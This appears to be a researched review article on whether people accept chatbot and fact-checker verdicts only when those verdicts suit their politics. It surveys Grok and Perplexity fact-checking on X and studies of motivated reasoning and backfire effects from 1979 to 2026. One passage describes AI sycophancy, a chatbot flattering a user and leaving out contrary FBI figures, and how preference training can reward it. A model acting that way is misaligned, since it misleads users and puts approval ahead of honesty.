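# Do people accept an AI's verdict only when it agrees with them?

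## What counts as accepting a verdict

Fact-checking means testing a public claim against the evidence and publishing a verdict that it is true, false, or impossible to verify. Journalists long did most of this work. Since 2025, very large numbers of people have also asked chatbots to do it, especially on the social network X, where anyone can tag Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, beneath a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests of this kind to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. According to the online publication Indicator, the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X was "@grok is this true?" *Fact-check?* (2026) notes from spot-checks that some users tag the bot only to mock the poster, but most of the requests seem to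 express real doubt.

An AI's answer is often unwelcome. In August 2025, Donald Trump posted on Truth Social, his media company's social network, that crime in Washington was "totally out of control". The network had just added a chatbot, Truth Search AI. *New chatbot on Trump's Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him* (Harwell, 2025) reported that the chatbot, in answer to that claim, said crime was not out of control and that the FBI and the Justice Department had recorded "substantial declines in violent crime" through 2024.

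Suppose the person asking is a Trump voter who believed the post. The verdict is uncongenial to her, meaning unfavourable to what she already believes or to her party. The same verdict is congenial, or favourable, to a Democrat who reads it. Does the Trump voter accept it?

### Belief change, approval and source choice

Whether people accept an AI's verdict only when it agrees with them depends on what "accept" means, and researchers have measured at least three things under that name. Belief change is how far a person's belief in the claim moves after she sees the verdict. Suppose she would have rated the crime trend 5 without the verdict, on a scale from 1 ("gone down a lot") to 5 ("gone up a lot"), and rates it 4 after seeing it. Her belief has changed by a point, even though she still wrongly thinks crime has gone up. Approval is how she rates the answer or its source, for example as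 fair, trustworthy or satisfying. Source choice is which fact-checker or chatbot she picks when she is free to pick.

She can do any one of these without the others. She might conclude that crime has fallen, but call the answer biased and take her next question to a different chatbot. She might find the answer courteous and thorough but still believe that crime is soaring. Or she might keep using Truth Search AI because it is in the sidebar of an app she already has open, without liking or believing its answers.

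A group of people can move toward a claim and still rate the article that reports it as less accurate. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, by Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, describes an experiment during the 2016 presidential campaign in which Americans read a news article about Trump's convention speech, which had portrayed crime as rising. For some readers, the article also included FBI figures showing a long decline. In one of the two samples, Trump supporters who saw the figures gave answers closer to them, putting the crime trend at 3.31 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.17 among those who did not. Yet the supporters who saw the figures also rated the article as less accurate and less fair, and gave federal crime statistics in general a lower rating, 2.7 rather than 3.0 on a four-point scale. Their opinion of Trump did not measurably change. Because the experiment compared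 groups, it cannot show whether the individuals who changed their view of crime were the same ones who rated the article lower.

People can also approve of a verdict without changing their beliefs. In September 2026 the US government launched a chatbot on its America.gov site, and on the first day its answers contradicted Trump about the 2020 election. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, shared a screenshot of its statement that Joe Biden had won. "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration," he wrote (quoted in The Straits Times, *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, 2026). Schiff almost certainly believed this already. A study that recorded only such praise would not show whether the chatbot changes minds.

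To measure approval, researchers usually ask people how far they agree with statements about an answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers using seven such statements, including "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair", and converted the replies to a scale from 0 to 1. Approval averaged about 0.75 when an answer argued the rater's own side of an issue and less than 0.5 when it argued the other side. An answer with a paragraph for each side scored 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals. Approval therefore depended strongly on agreement, but the questions were about values, such as whether abortion should be legal, so there was no factual verdict to believe or reject.

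People can choose a source that shares their politics and still be persuaded by one that doesn't. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built one chatbot that drew on left-leaning news outlets and another that drew on right-leaning ones, and let 293 Americans choose between them to check headlines. The left-leaning chatbot was chosen by 88.8% of liberals, and the right-leaning one by 64.2% of conservatives. In a companion study, different participants had to use both, and their trust in the headlines generally followed the verdict, whichever chatbot gave it. Many people therefore seem to pass over a source that would have influenced them. A similar split has begun to appear on X. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that users who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse holds for Perplexity.

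People do not always choose the source they think is most useful. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

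Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when accuracy or independent judgement calls for something else. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) defines it by three signs: agreement, flattery, and giving more supporting than opposing considerations. A sycophantic chatbot might tell the Trump voter that she is right to be alarmed and leave out the FBI figures. In the paper's survey of 249 experts, 84.7% correctly predicted that an ordinary chatbot would be sycophantic on average.

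Approval also matters because developers train models on it. In preference training, they adjust a model toward answers that people rate higher, or that a reward model (a second model trained on people's choices) rates higher. If raters comparing two answers about crime in Washington tend to pick the one that matches their politics, their picks can push the model toward agreement, even if they would all have believed the unwelcome answer.

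### Strong and weak forms of the question

The claim that people accept an AI's verdict only when it agrees with them can be stated more exactly using two averages. Let *c* be the average distance belief moves toward a congenial verdict, and *u* the average distance it moves toward an uncongenial one.

The strong form of the claim is that *u* is zero or negative. If *u* is zero, the unwelcome verdict has no effect. If *u* is negative, there is a backfire effect, where the correction strengthens the false belief and the Trump voter becomes surer that crime is out of control.

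The claim also has two weaker forms. In the discounting form, people move toward an unwelcome verdict, but less far than they would toward a welcome one, so *u* is positive but smaller than *c*. In the dislike form, *u* and *c* are equal, but people rate the unwelcome verdict lower and avoid its source.

If the strong form is right, fact-checks are useless for people who hold the false belief. If the discounting form is right, they work slowly. If the dislike form is right, they work well on anyone who sees them, but fewer and fewer of the people who need them may see them.

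Nyhan and colleagues tested hypotheses close to the strong and discounting forms, which they called "motivated resistance" and "differential acceptance". Their crime experiment counts against the strong form, because the plain fact-check reduced the mistaken belief by similar amounts among Trump supporters and Clinton supporters. Trump supporters also rated the article lower, which fits the dislike form, although the experiment did not measure what anyone would choose to read next. In another version of the article, Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, rejected the figures and attacked the FBI. Compared with people who had read an article about birdwatching, Clinton supporters in one sample put the crime trend 1.12 points lower and Trump supporters about half a point lower. That looks like discounting, but the gap between the camps is no longer statistically significant if the comparison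 is with readers of Trump's uncorrected claim. The same correction can therefore fit different forms depending on what else the article says.

The usual explanation for the strong and discounting forms is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than the one most likely to be true. In his attack, Manafort suggested that the FBI was untrustworthy because it had not recommended indicting Hillary Clinton. A Trump supporter who dismisses the crime figures for that reason, but would have quoted the FBI if the figures had gone up, is engaged in motivated reasoning. However, a reader with honest grounds for doubting a source would also discount what it publishes, and an observer may not be able to tell the two apart.

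Both kinds of reader are responding to a source cue, which is information about who is speaking, such as a party, a profession or an "AI" label, rather than about what is said. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans each talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message describing the chatbot as biased against the participant's party made the conversation less persuasive.

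### How a typical experiment works

Watching what people do on X cannot settle which form is right, because users who ask a chatbot about a post differ from users who scroll past it, and some have made up their minds before asking. Experimenters therefore randomly assign who sees a verdict. With enough participants, this makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so the verdict caused any later difference between them.

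In the fullest version of the design, participants rate their belief in a claim, see a verdict (or, in the control group, something irrelevant), and rate the claim again. The effect of the verdict is the average change in the treated group minus the average change in the control group. The first rating shows how far each person's rating can still move in either direction. A Democrat who already gives Trump's crime claim the lowest possible rating can't lower it further when a chatbot agrees with her, so a comparison that ignored this limit would make the verdict she agrees with look too weak.

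Actual studies often leave out part of the ideal design. Nyhan and colleagues had a control group but measured beliefs only afterwards, relying on random assignment to make the groups' starting beliefs equal. In the study by He and colleagues, participants rated headlines before and after using a chatbot, but no separate group rated them twice without one, so some of the change could come from being asked again. The ratings also measured trust in a headline, which is close to belief in it but not quite the same.

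A study also needs to balance its claims politically. Both of the fact-checks that Nyhan and colleagues tested corrected Trump. In such a study, only Trump supporters receive verdicts against their own side, so any gap between the camps might reflect some other difference between the two electorates. A study by He and colleagues used a balanced set of claims. They collected 200 political headlines, half of them false, and had a separate sample of 356 people rate how good each would be for Democrats or Republicans if it were true. After discarding the 43 that favoured neither party, they drew 33 at random from each of four groups: true headlines that favoured the left, true headlines that favoured the right, and false headlines that favoured each side. Each participant saw eight headlines, two from each group.

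Studies that include both true and false claims can measure truth discernment, which is a person's average belief in the true claims minus their average belief in the false ones. Someone who rates true headlines at 3.5 and false ones at 2.5 has a discernment of 1. If a warning lowered all their ratings by one point, it would seem to work when judged only by belief in false headlines, but their discernment would still be 1.

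Discernment also depends on whether the verdicts are right. In the study where participants used both chatbots, correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by 0.93 points on a five-point scale and lowered trust in false ones by 0.78, widening the gap between the two by about 1.7 points. Wrong verdicts lowered trust in true headlines by 0.96 points and raised trust in false ones by 0.45. These were a minority, since He and colleagues had set up both chatbots for fact-checking and had them cite professional fact-checkers where possible. Chatbot verdicts are less reliable on X. Renault and colleagues compared the two bots there with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts and found that Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the humans agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

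People can therefore be right to reject an unwelcome "no". In June 2025 Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, posted photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on the floor after Trump had sent them to Los Angeles. ChatGPT and Grok both dated the pictures to the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan. *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025) established that they were wrong, because the San Francisco Chronicle had published the photographs the same day that Newsom posted them. A Democrat who rejected the chatbots' verdict would have been right, but she would score as resistant on any measure of belief change.

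## 1979 to 2015: experiments in which people rejected unwelcome facts

The belief that partisans reject unwelcome facts came from about three decades of experiments, most of them on American university students. Researchers often asked people to rate the quality of evidence or to say how much it had changed their minds. Few experiments tested whether people still believed a specific false claim after reading a correction.

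### Two studies of the death penalty

The best-known early experiment comes from *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared them across states. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so the methods could not explain why one side preferred a study.

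Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated the experiment, describe the procedure. For each study, a student first saw a card stating only the result and rated, from -8 to 8, how far it had changed her views. She then read about the method and criticisms of it, and rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was. Finally, she reported again how far her views had changed.

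Students who supported the death penalty gave the study that found a deterrent effect an average of 1.4 for how convincing it was, and the other study -1.8. Opponents gave the same two studies -2.1 and 0.1. This is called biased assimilation, in which people take evidence that agrees with them at face value and look for faults in equally good evidence that doesn't. After both studies, supporters said they had become more favourable to capital punishment by 1.5 points, and opponents said they had become less favourable by 1.7.

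In less famous answers, given after seeing only the result card, students in both camps reported moving toward each result, but about half as far when it was unwelcome. When the card reported a deterrent effect, supporters said their belief in deterrence had risen by 1.9 points, and opponents said theirs had risen by 0.7. When it reported no deterrent effect, opponents reported moving 1.6 points toward that finding and supporters 0.9. This pattern fits the discounting form of the claim. Students reported moving away from a result only after they had read about the methods and their flaws. A fact-checker's verdict is arguably more like the bare result than like a result presented with its weaknesses.

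All these shifts are self-reported, and people may not know how far their views have moved. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization on capital punishment when they asked people to report their own change. But Guess and Coppock point out that no replication has found it by comparing people's stated attitudes before and after. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real shifts from a moderate to a more extreme position happen, but infrequently. The 1979 experiment also had no control group, since every student read both studies. In 2014, Guess and Coppock closely reproduced its ratings and self-reports with 118 people. In the same experiment, they randomly assigned others to different mixtures of evidence, and people moved toward whatever evidence they received. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*,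 argue that even real polarization need not be a sign of bias.

The finding about ratings is better supported, and later researchers worked out how the ratings arise. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) had 54 students rate short arguments for and against seven policies. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because courts might condemn innocent people. Students spent longer on the arguments they disagreed with, thought of more objections to them and judged them weaker.

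Edwards and Smith also called the polarization of 1979 a "logical consequence" of the lopsided ratings. That does not follow, because people can rate evidence poorly and still shift their views toward it, as Trump supporters did in the 2016 crime experiment.

### Why both sides think the news is against them

Partisans often complain that the news is biased against them, which is surprising if they find support for their views in mixed evidence. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) studied this in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, using television coverage of the 1982 massacre of civilians in two Beirut refugee camps. Christian militiamen carried out the killings after the Israeli army moved into West Beirut, and people disagreed sharply about how much Israel was to blame.

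In one experiment, 144 Stanford students watched 36 minutes of network news. Of these, 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 had mixed or neutral feelings. They rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair. The pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9 on average and the pro-Arab students 6.7. This is the hostile media effect, in which opposing partisans each see the same coverage as slanted against their side.

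The two groups also remembered the programmes differently. Pro-Arab students recalled that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16% and 57%. Each group expected the programmes to turn neutral viewers against its side. Differences in recall did not fully explain the charges of bias, because the two camps disagreed about fairness even among students who remembered the content similarly. Vallone and colleagues suggest that people who are sure one side is entirely right will think a mixed account unfair, whichever side they favour.

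Partisans who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias. Knowledge and emotional involvement were closely correlated in this sample, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Strong feelings seem necessary, though. In earlier pilot studies with articles about the 1980 presidential election, the researchers found no general tendency to see hostile bias, and few participants cared much about either candidate.

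The experiment measured approval and perceived political slant. It did not test whether the broadcasts changed anyone's mind about who was to blame.

### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

By the 1970s critics were objecting that people's existing beliefs could also explain the results of every experiment said to show motivated reasoning. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed this research and tried to explain how a wish could affect reasoning.

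She distinguished two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the correct conclusion and use the methods of reasoning they think most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular conclusion and use the methods most likely to produce it. If the Trump voter is about to move to Washington and wants to know whether it is safe, she has an accuracy goal and may look carefully at the FBI's figures. If she is arguing with her brother-in-law about Trump, she may have a directional goal and remember every carjacking she has read about that year.

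Much of Kunda's evidence on accuracy goals came from experiments that raised the stakes of being wrong. In a simulated murder trial, for example, people were less swayed by the order of the evidence if they expected to have to justify their judgement of guilt, but only when they were told about this requirement before seeing the evidence. In several other studies, urging people to be accurate did not remove their bias.

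Kunda argued that directional goals work through memory. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university recalls her past successes more readily than her failures, and may invent a theory that her personality suits academic work. She does not notice that her search was selective, so her conclusion seems objective to her. But she still needs a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and sometimes she cannot find one. People believe what they want to, Kunda wrote, "only to the extent that reason permits". When there are strong arguments for a conclusion they dislike, they often accept it.

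Later writers often cited motivated reasoning to explain why facts fail to persuade, which makes Kunda's limit on directional reasoning easy to overlook. Her theory fits the discounting form better than the strong form. It implies that people will easily dismiss a vague verdict on a disputed question but will often accept a clear one backed by good evidence.

### Arguing back and choosing what to read

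*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) combined these ideas in two experiments on affirmative action and gun control, with 126 and 136 participants. The experiments measured how people rated arguments, what objections they raised, which arguments they chose to read, and their attitudes before and after.

As in the earlier work, participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They argued against opposing arguments and accepted supporting ones uncritically. When free to choose whose arguments to read, they sought out sources likely to agree with them. Their attitudes also became more extreme, especially among people who started with the strongest views and the most politically sophisticated.

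Taber and Lodge found the 1979 evidence of polarization unconvincing, and they improved on self-reports by measuring people's attitudes before and after. But these were attitudes toward policies. Someone can become more opposed to gun control while believing every statistic she reads, because she also cares about self-defence or distrusts the government. The experiments are good evidence about what people approve of and which sources they choose, but they don't show what happens when a fact-checker tells people that a claim is false.

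### Corrections that backfired

Nyhan and Reifler, who both later worked on the 2016 crime experiment, ran four experiments in 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. They reported the results in *When Corrections Fail* (2010). Participants read a mock news article in which a politician made a misleading statement. Some of them, chosen at random, read a version that also contained a correction. Everyone then rated their agreement with the false claim on a scale from 1 to 5.

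Nyhan and Reifler expected the effect to depend on ideology, and estimated the equation

belief = β₀ + β₁·C + β₂·I + β₃·C·I + β₄·K

where *C* is 1 for people who saw the correction and 0 for everyone else, *I* is ideology from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and *K* is political knowledge. The effect of the correction on someone with ideology *I* is β₁ + β₃·*I*. If this is negative, the correction reduced the false belief. If it is zero, the correction did nothing, and if it is positive, the correction backfired.

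The first experiment, with 130 participants, concerned the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction just before the American invasion of 2003. The article quoted a speech by President George W. Bush, and the correction described the official Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had no stockpiles. Among conservatives, 32% of those who saw no correction agreed with the claim, compared with 64% of those who saw one. Among everyone else, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it.

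Conservatives ended up further from the truth after the correction. Nyhan and Reifler reasoned that if conservatives had merely distrusted the press, they would have ignored the correction and kept their original view. The proposed explanation is that people who argue hard against an unwelcome fact think of many reasons for their original view, and may finish with more reasons in mind than they started with.

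The other three experiments drew on a second group of 197 students. One repeated the Iraq test with a simpler article and question, and this time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. Another corrected Bush's claim that his tax cuts had increased government revenue. That correction backfired, as 67% of conservatives who read it agreed with the claim, compared with 36% of those who did not. The last tested a claim that appealed to liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research, when he had only placed limits on federal funding for it. The correction reduced belief in the ban among moderates and conservatives, but had no statistically significant effect on liberals.

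The corrections therefore backfired in two of the four experiments. Nyhan and Reifler also mention a further experiment, about a claim in a Michael Moore film, which produced no significant results of interest. The groups in which corrections backfired were small. Only 33 conservatives took part in the first Iraq experiment, so the doubling of agreement amounts to four or five people. The wording of the question may also have mattered. Participants were asked whether Iraq had had the weapons but Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed them just before the troops arrived, and they could agree while accepting that nobody had found any. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that the result may have changed in the repeat because the wording was simpler, because conservatives had come to care less about the war, or because the Bush administration had moved away from weapons as its justification.

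### What this research predicted for fact-checkers

These experiments imply that a fact-checker who is equally rigorous with both parties will be unpopular with both. Each side would find fault with the verdicts against it and see the fact-checker as hostile, and the best-informed partisans would complain the most. People would prefer a source that shares their politics. Long explanations might do harm, because they give an unwilling reader more to argue with. On the most pessimistic reading, people would move little toward a verdict they dislike, and committed partisans may move away from it.

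If the pessimists are right, a reputation for neutrality should give a chatbot little advantage over a newspaper. Vallone and colleagues expected even the most impartial referees and arbitrators to be accused of bias. In their second round of experiments, Nyhan and Reifler attributed the same article to either the New York Times or Fox News and found no significant difference in how well the corrections worked. They thought, however, that changing only the publication's name might have been too subtle.

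The prediction about ratings has the most support. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) combined many experiments on partisan bias, the tendency to judge the same information more favourably when it suits one's own politics. The average correlation was 0.245, a modest effect, and was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). Support for the prediction that corrections strengthen false beliefs came mainly from two small groups of conservative students.

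The backfire effect was nevertheless the finding that caught the public's attention. It seemed to explain why polls in March 2006 found that 41% of Republicans still believed Iraq had possessed the weapons just before the invasion. Press critics had been calling on journalists to challenge false statements more aggressively, and the experiment, which used realistic news articles, suggested that this could make things worse. The effect also agreed with decades of psychology research. In July 2010 the Boston Globe published an essay on the research by Joe Keohane, "How facts backfire", with the subheading "a surprising threat to democracy: our brains". Nyhan (2010) shared the essay in *Boston Globe article on correcting misperceptions*.

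Specialists were gloomy too. In the summary of *Misinformation and Fact-Checking*, a review for journalists and the public, Nyhan and Reifler described the academic research as painting "a pessimistic picture" and false beliefs as hard to correct. Their original paper had been more guarded than the headlines. In it, they wrote that people do not simply believe whatever they want, and they called for tests on more representative samples. From 2016, larger experiments mostly failed to reproduce the backfire effect.

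## 2016 to 2024: larger experiments in which corrections moved both parties

In a 2010 experiment, a correction seemed to make conservatives more certain that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction, but only 33 conservatives took part. From 2016, political scientists repeated the test with thousands of adults and dozens of claims. They measured belief in specific false statements and found little support for the idea that people accept a correction only when it agrees with their politics.

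### The search for backfire

*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) reports five experiments covering 52 political issues, with more than 10,100 people. Wood and Porter recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and showed them misleading statements by politicians of both parties, with or without a correction. The issues included polarized topics on which earlier research predicted backfire. In the final version of the paper, they report that no correction backfired.

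*The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, breaks the results down by ideology. Corrections moved liberals significantly toward the facts on 85% of issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%. On the remaining issues, a group may have been too small to show an effect. The absence of backfire is more informative, because even if corrections did nothing, chance alone would produce a significant result in the wrong direction about once in every forty tests.

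Poynter (2016), a journalism institute that interviewed Wood and Porter, reported that an early draft of their study covered 8,100 people and 36 issues, and that a correction backfired on only one issue, Iraqi weapons. The effect disappeared when Wood and Porter used simpler wording, much as it had when Nyhan and Reifler repeated their own Iraq test.

Nyhan and colleagues point out that the size of readers' response to corrections still varied with their ideology on about 80% of the issues Wood and Porter tested. This fits the discounting form of the claim.

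Nyhan, who co-wrote the 2010 study, later argued that other researchers and the media had exaggerated its importance. In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021), he described an emerging consensus that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

### Correcting a candidate during a campaign

People surveyed about an obscure topic may have little reason to resist a correction, or may not know enough to argue with it. Nyhan and colleagues therefore ran their two experiments at the height of the 2016 presidential race, when partisan feeling was strong. Their crime experiment used samples of 1,203 and 2,983 people. Compared with Trump's claim alone, the FBI figures lowered his supporters' estimate of the crime trend by 0.86 points in one sample and 0.97 in the other, on a five-point scale. Clinton supporters' estimates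 fell by 0.61 and 0.92 points.

In the other experiment, the researchers asked 1,546 people to watch the first debate between Trump and Clinton, then surveyed them as soon as it ended. Participants read Trump's statement that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. A random half also read that unemployment had fallen in both states and that each had gained 70,000 jobs in a year. Everyone then said whether unemployment there had gone up or down, using the same scale as in the crime experiment.

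Trump supporters averaged 3.14 without the fact-check and 2.60 with it, while Clinton supporters averaged 2.70 and 2.36. The correction therefore moved Trump supporters, to whom it was unwelcome, by 0.54 points and Clinton supporters by 0.34, though the difference was not statistically significant. Trump supporters moved about a quarter of the way to the lowest possible answer and Clinton supporters about a fifth, so the Trump supporters' higher starting average does not hide any discounting of the correction.

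Five days later the researchers asked the same people about the candidates. Among the 527 Trump and Clinton supporters in this follow-up, those who had seen the fact-check were no less likely to plan to vote for Trump, and his supporters did not like him measurably less. They were somewhat less likely to say he had won the debate.

### Why a belief can change without changing a vote

It may seem odd that people could learn that a candidate had misled them and not think worse of him. But an opinion of a candidate depends on many beliefs, and a simple model treats it as a weighted sum:

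*A* = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*b*ₙ

Here *A* is how favourably a voter sees the candidate, each *b* is one of her beliefs, and each *w* is how much that belief matters to her opinion. If a fact-check changes *b*₁, her opinion changes by *w*₁ times as much. Suppose a Trump supporter gives the crime trend a weight of 0.1. A fact-check that lowers her estimate of crime by 0.86 points would then lower her opinion of Trump by 0.086 points.

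The crime experiment could not have detected such a small change. In its two samples, the fact-check lowered Trump's rating among his own supporters by an estimated 0.10 and 0.21 points out of 5, with margins of error of about a quarter of a point. These results are consistent with no change, but also with a fall of nearly half a point, so "no measurable effect" does not prove that supporters did not care.

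A vote is harder to change than an opinion because it is a choice between candidates. A Trump supporter who likes him slightly less will still vote for him unless she now prefers Clinton. She may also back him for reasons the correction doesn't address, such as immigration or judges, in which case she can accept the FBI's figures and still vote for him.

People may give any single falsehood especially little weight when the politician has a reputation for exaggeration. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that Trump's reputation could have made people readier to accept a fact-check while preparing his supporters to excuse him. They tested only one correction at a time, and a long series might do more damage.

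People might also accept a fact but explain it in a way that suits their side. For example, a Trump supporter might concede that crime has fallen and credit tougher policing. The researchers looked for this in the crime experiment and did not find it. The two camps did differ in how accurate they thought the article was. On a four-point scale, including the fact-check raised Clinton supporters' ratings of the article by 0.40 and 0.65 points in the two samples, and lowered Trump supporters' ratings by 0.17 and 0.21 points.

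### How large the effect is

American elections are an unusual setting, so Wood and Porter also tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They worked with local fact-checking organizations and surveyed around 2,000 people in each country in September and October 2020, according to IFLScience's *Factchecking is actually very effective in challenging disinformation*. The 22 fact-checks covered subjects such as local politics, crime and the economy. On average they reduced belief in the false claim by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Reading the false claim without a correction raised belief in it by less than 0.07 points, so the fact-checks did much more than offset the effect of showing people the claim.

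To compare studies that use different scales, researchers usually divide the difference between two groups' average answers by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. The result is called *d*. A *d* of 0 means the fact-check had no effect on average. If *d* is 0.3 and answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the fact-check holds a more accurate belief than about 62% of those who did not.

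In a meta-analysis titled *Fact-Checking*, Walter, Cohen and colleagues (2020) pooled 30 results on political misinformation from 20,963 people and found an average effect of *d* = 0.29. The effect was weaker when the fact-check used a graded "truth scale", refuted only part of a claim, or concerned a campaign statement. An earlier meta-analysis of 65 studies, on subjects from health to marketing, found a moderate effect overall. According to PsyPost (2018), misinformation about politics was harder to correct than misinformation about health, particularly among well-educated partisans.

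In a later dispute, the result depended heavily on what was averaged. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded in a 2023 meta-analysis that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, not successful. After they fixed some coding errors, their estimate of *d* was 0.11, not significantly different from zero.

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objected that this figure mixed two quantities. Suppose that people who have never heard a false claim rate their belief in it at 20 out of 100, people who have heard it rate it at 60, and people who have heard both the claim and a correction rate it at 40. The correction has lowered belief by 20 points, but 20 points of damage remain. The meta-analysis counted the improvement as positive and the remaining damage as negative, then averaged them, which in this example would give zero even though the correction undid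 half the damage. When Simmons separated the two quantities in the real data, the effect of corrections was *d* = 0.48 and the remaining damage was *d* = -0.39.

In a reply to a separate critique by Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the combined figure as a measure of whether corrections eliminate a false belief. They separately estimated how far corrections reduce it, with a *d* of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). They wrote that they had never suggested that corrections do nothing. But they warned that the published results contained fewer weak effects than expected, which may mean that researchers are leaving failed corrections unpublished. If so, the 0.39 estimate is too high.

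Simmons advises against quoting any of these averages, including his own, because the underlying studies are so different. That seems too strict for a rough answer. The estimates for politics and science both suggest that a typical correction moves beliefs by about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations soon after people read it. It reduces the false belief but doesn't eliminate it, a conclusion shared by the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*.

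Research from 2026 is largely consistent with these findings. Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, showed repeated fact-checks of posts about the Olympics to 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa, and found no backfire. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, describes a meta-analysis which found that direct fact-checking and alternative explanations modestly reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

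According to the consensus statement, corrections work best when they explain in detail why a claim is false. The older research had implied instead that long explanations might give unwilling readers more to argue with.

Some of the fall in false belief may come from general suspicion. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024) describes experiments with about 2,000 people each in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Common measures against misinformation, including fact-checking, lowered belief in false claims but also made people doubt true ones. Studies that correct false claims without measuring belief in true ones would miss this effect.

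### Whether people discount unwelcome corrections

Corrections could have a positive effect on average even if unwelcome ones worked much less well than welcome ones. Walter and colleagues found that people's existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge substantially weakened the effect of fact-checks. They were pessimistic about using fact-checks to challenge what people already believe, and thought fact-checks were better at reinforcing it.

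In two British experiments reported in *Would I lie to you?* (2023), people believed politicians' statements more if they supported the politician's party, but fact-checks still raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones overall. A gap between parties after a correction shows discounting only if the correction widened the gap, or if one side had more room to move. For example, if a Labour voter's belief in a false Labour claim falls from 7 to 5 while a Conservative's falls from 5 to 3, the Labour voter still believes it more, but the fact-check has moved both of them equally.

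A few researchers still report backfire. In *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks*, Duke summarizes a preprint she wrote with Diego Reinero and others, which found that corrections usually worked but partisan bias influenced belief more. Some corrections backfired, and this was more likely when the fact-checker belonged to the other party. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, 2025) reports no backfire from partisan fact-checkers in a smaller experiment with 216 people. If backfire does occur, it may depend more on who delivers the correction than on the unwelcome fact.

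### Warning labels among people who distrust fact-checkers

In a 2019 survey, 70% of Republicans said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. Martel and Rand (2024) ran 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans to test whether people who distrust fact-checkers ignore their warnings on social media posts. They reported the results in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*.

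The researchers first built an eight-question measure of trust in fact-checkers and gave it to 1,000 people. Republicans scored lower than Democrats, and the party gap was wider among people who knew more about the news. In the main experiments, participants saw true and false headlines and were randomly assigned to see either warning labels on most of the false ones or no labels at all. Participants rated the headlines' accuracy in ten experiments and how likely they would be to share them in eleven.

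Warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% on average, compared with the group that saw none, and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%, or about half the average effect on belief and two-thirds of the average effect on sharing. These participants saw headlines that suited either party, so the figures do not show how they responded to warnings on headlines that favored their own party.

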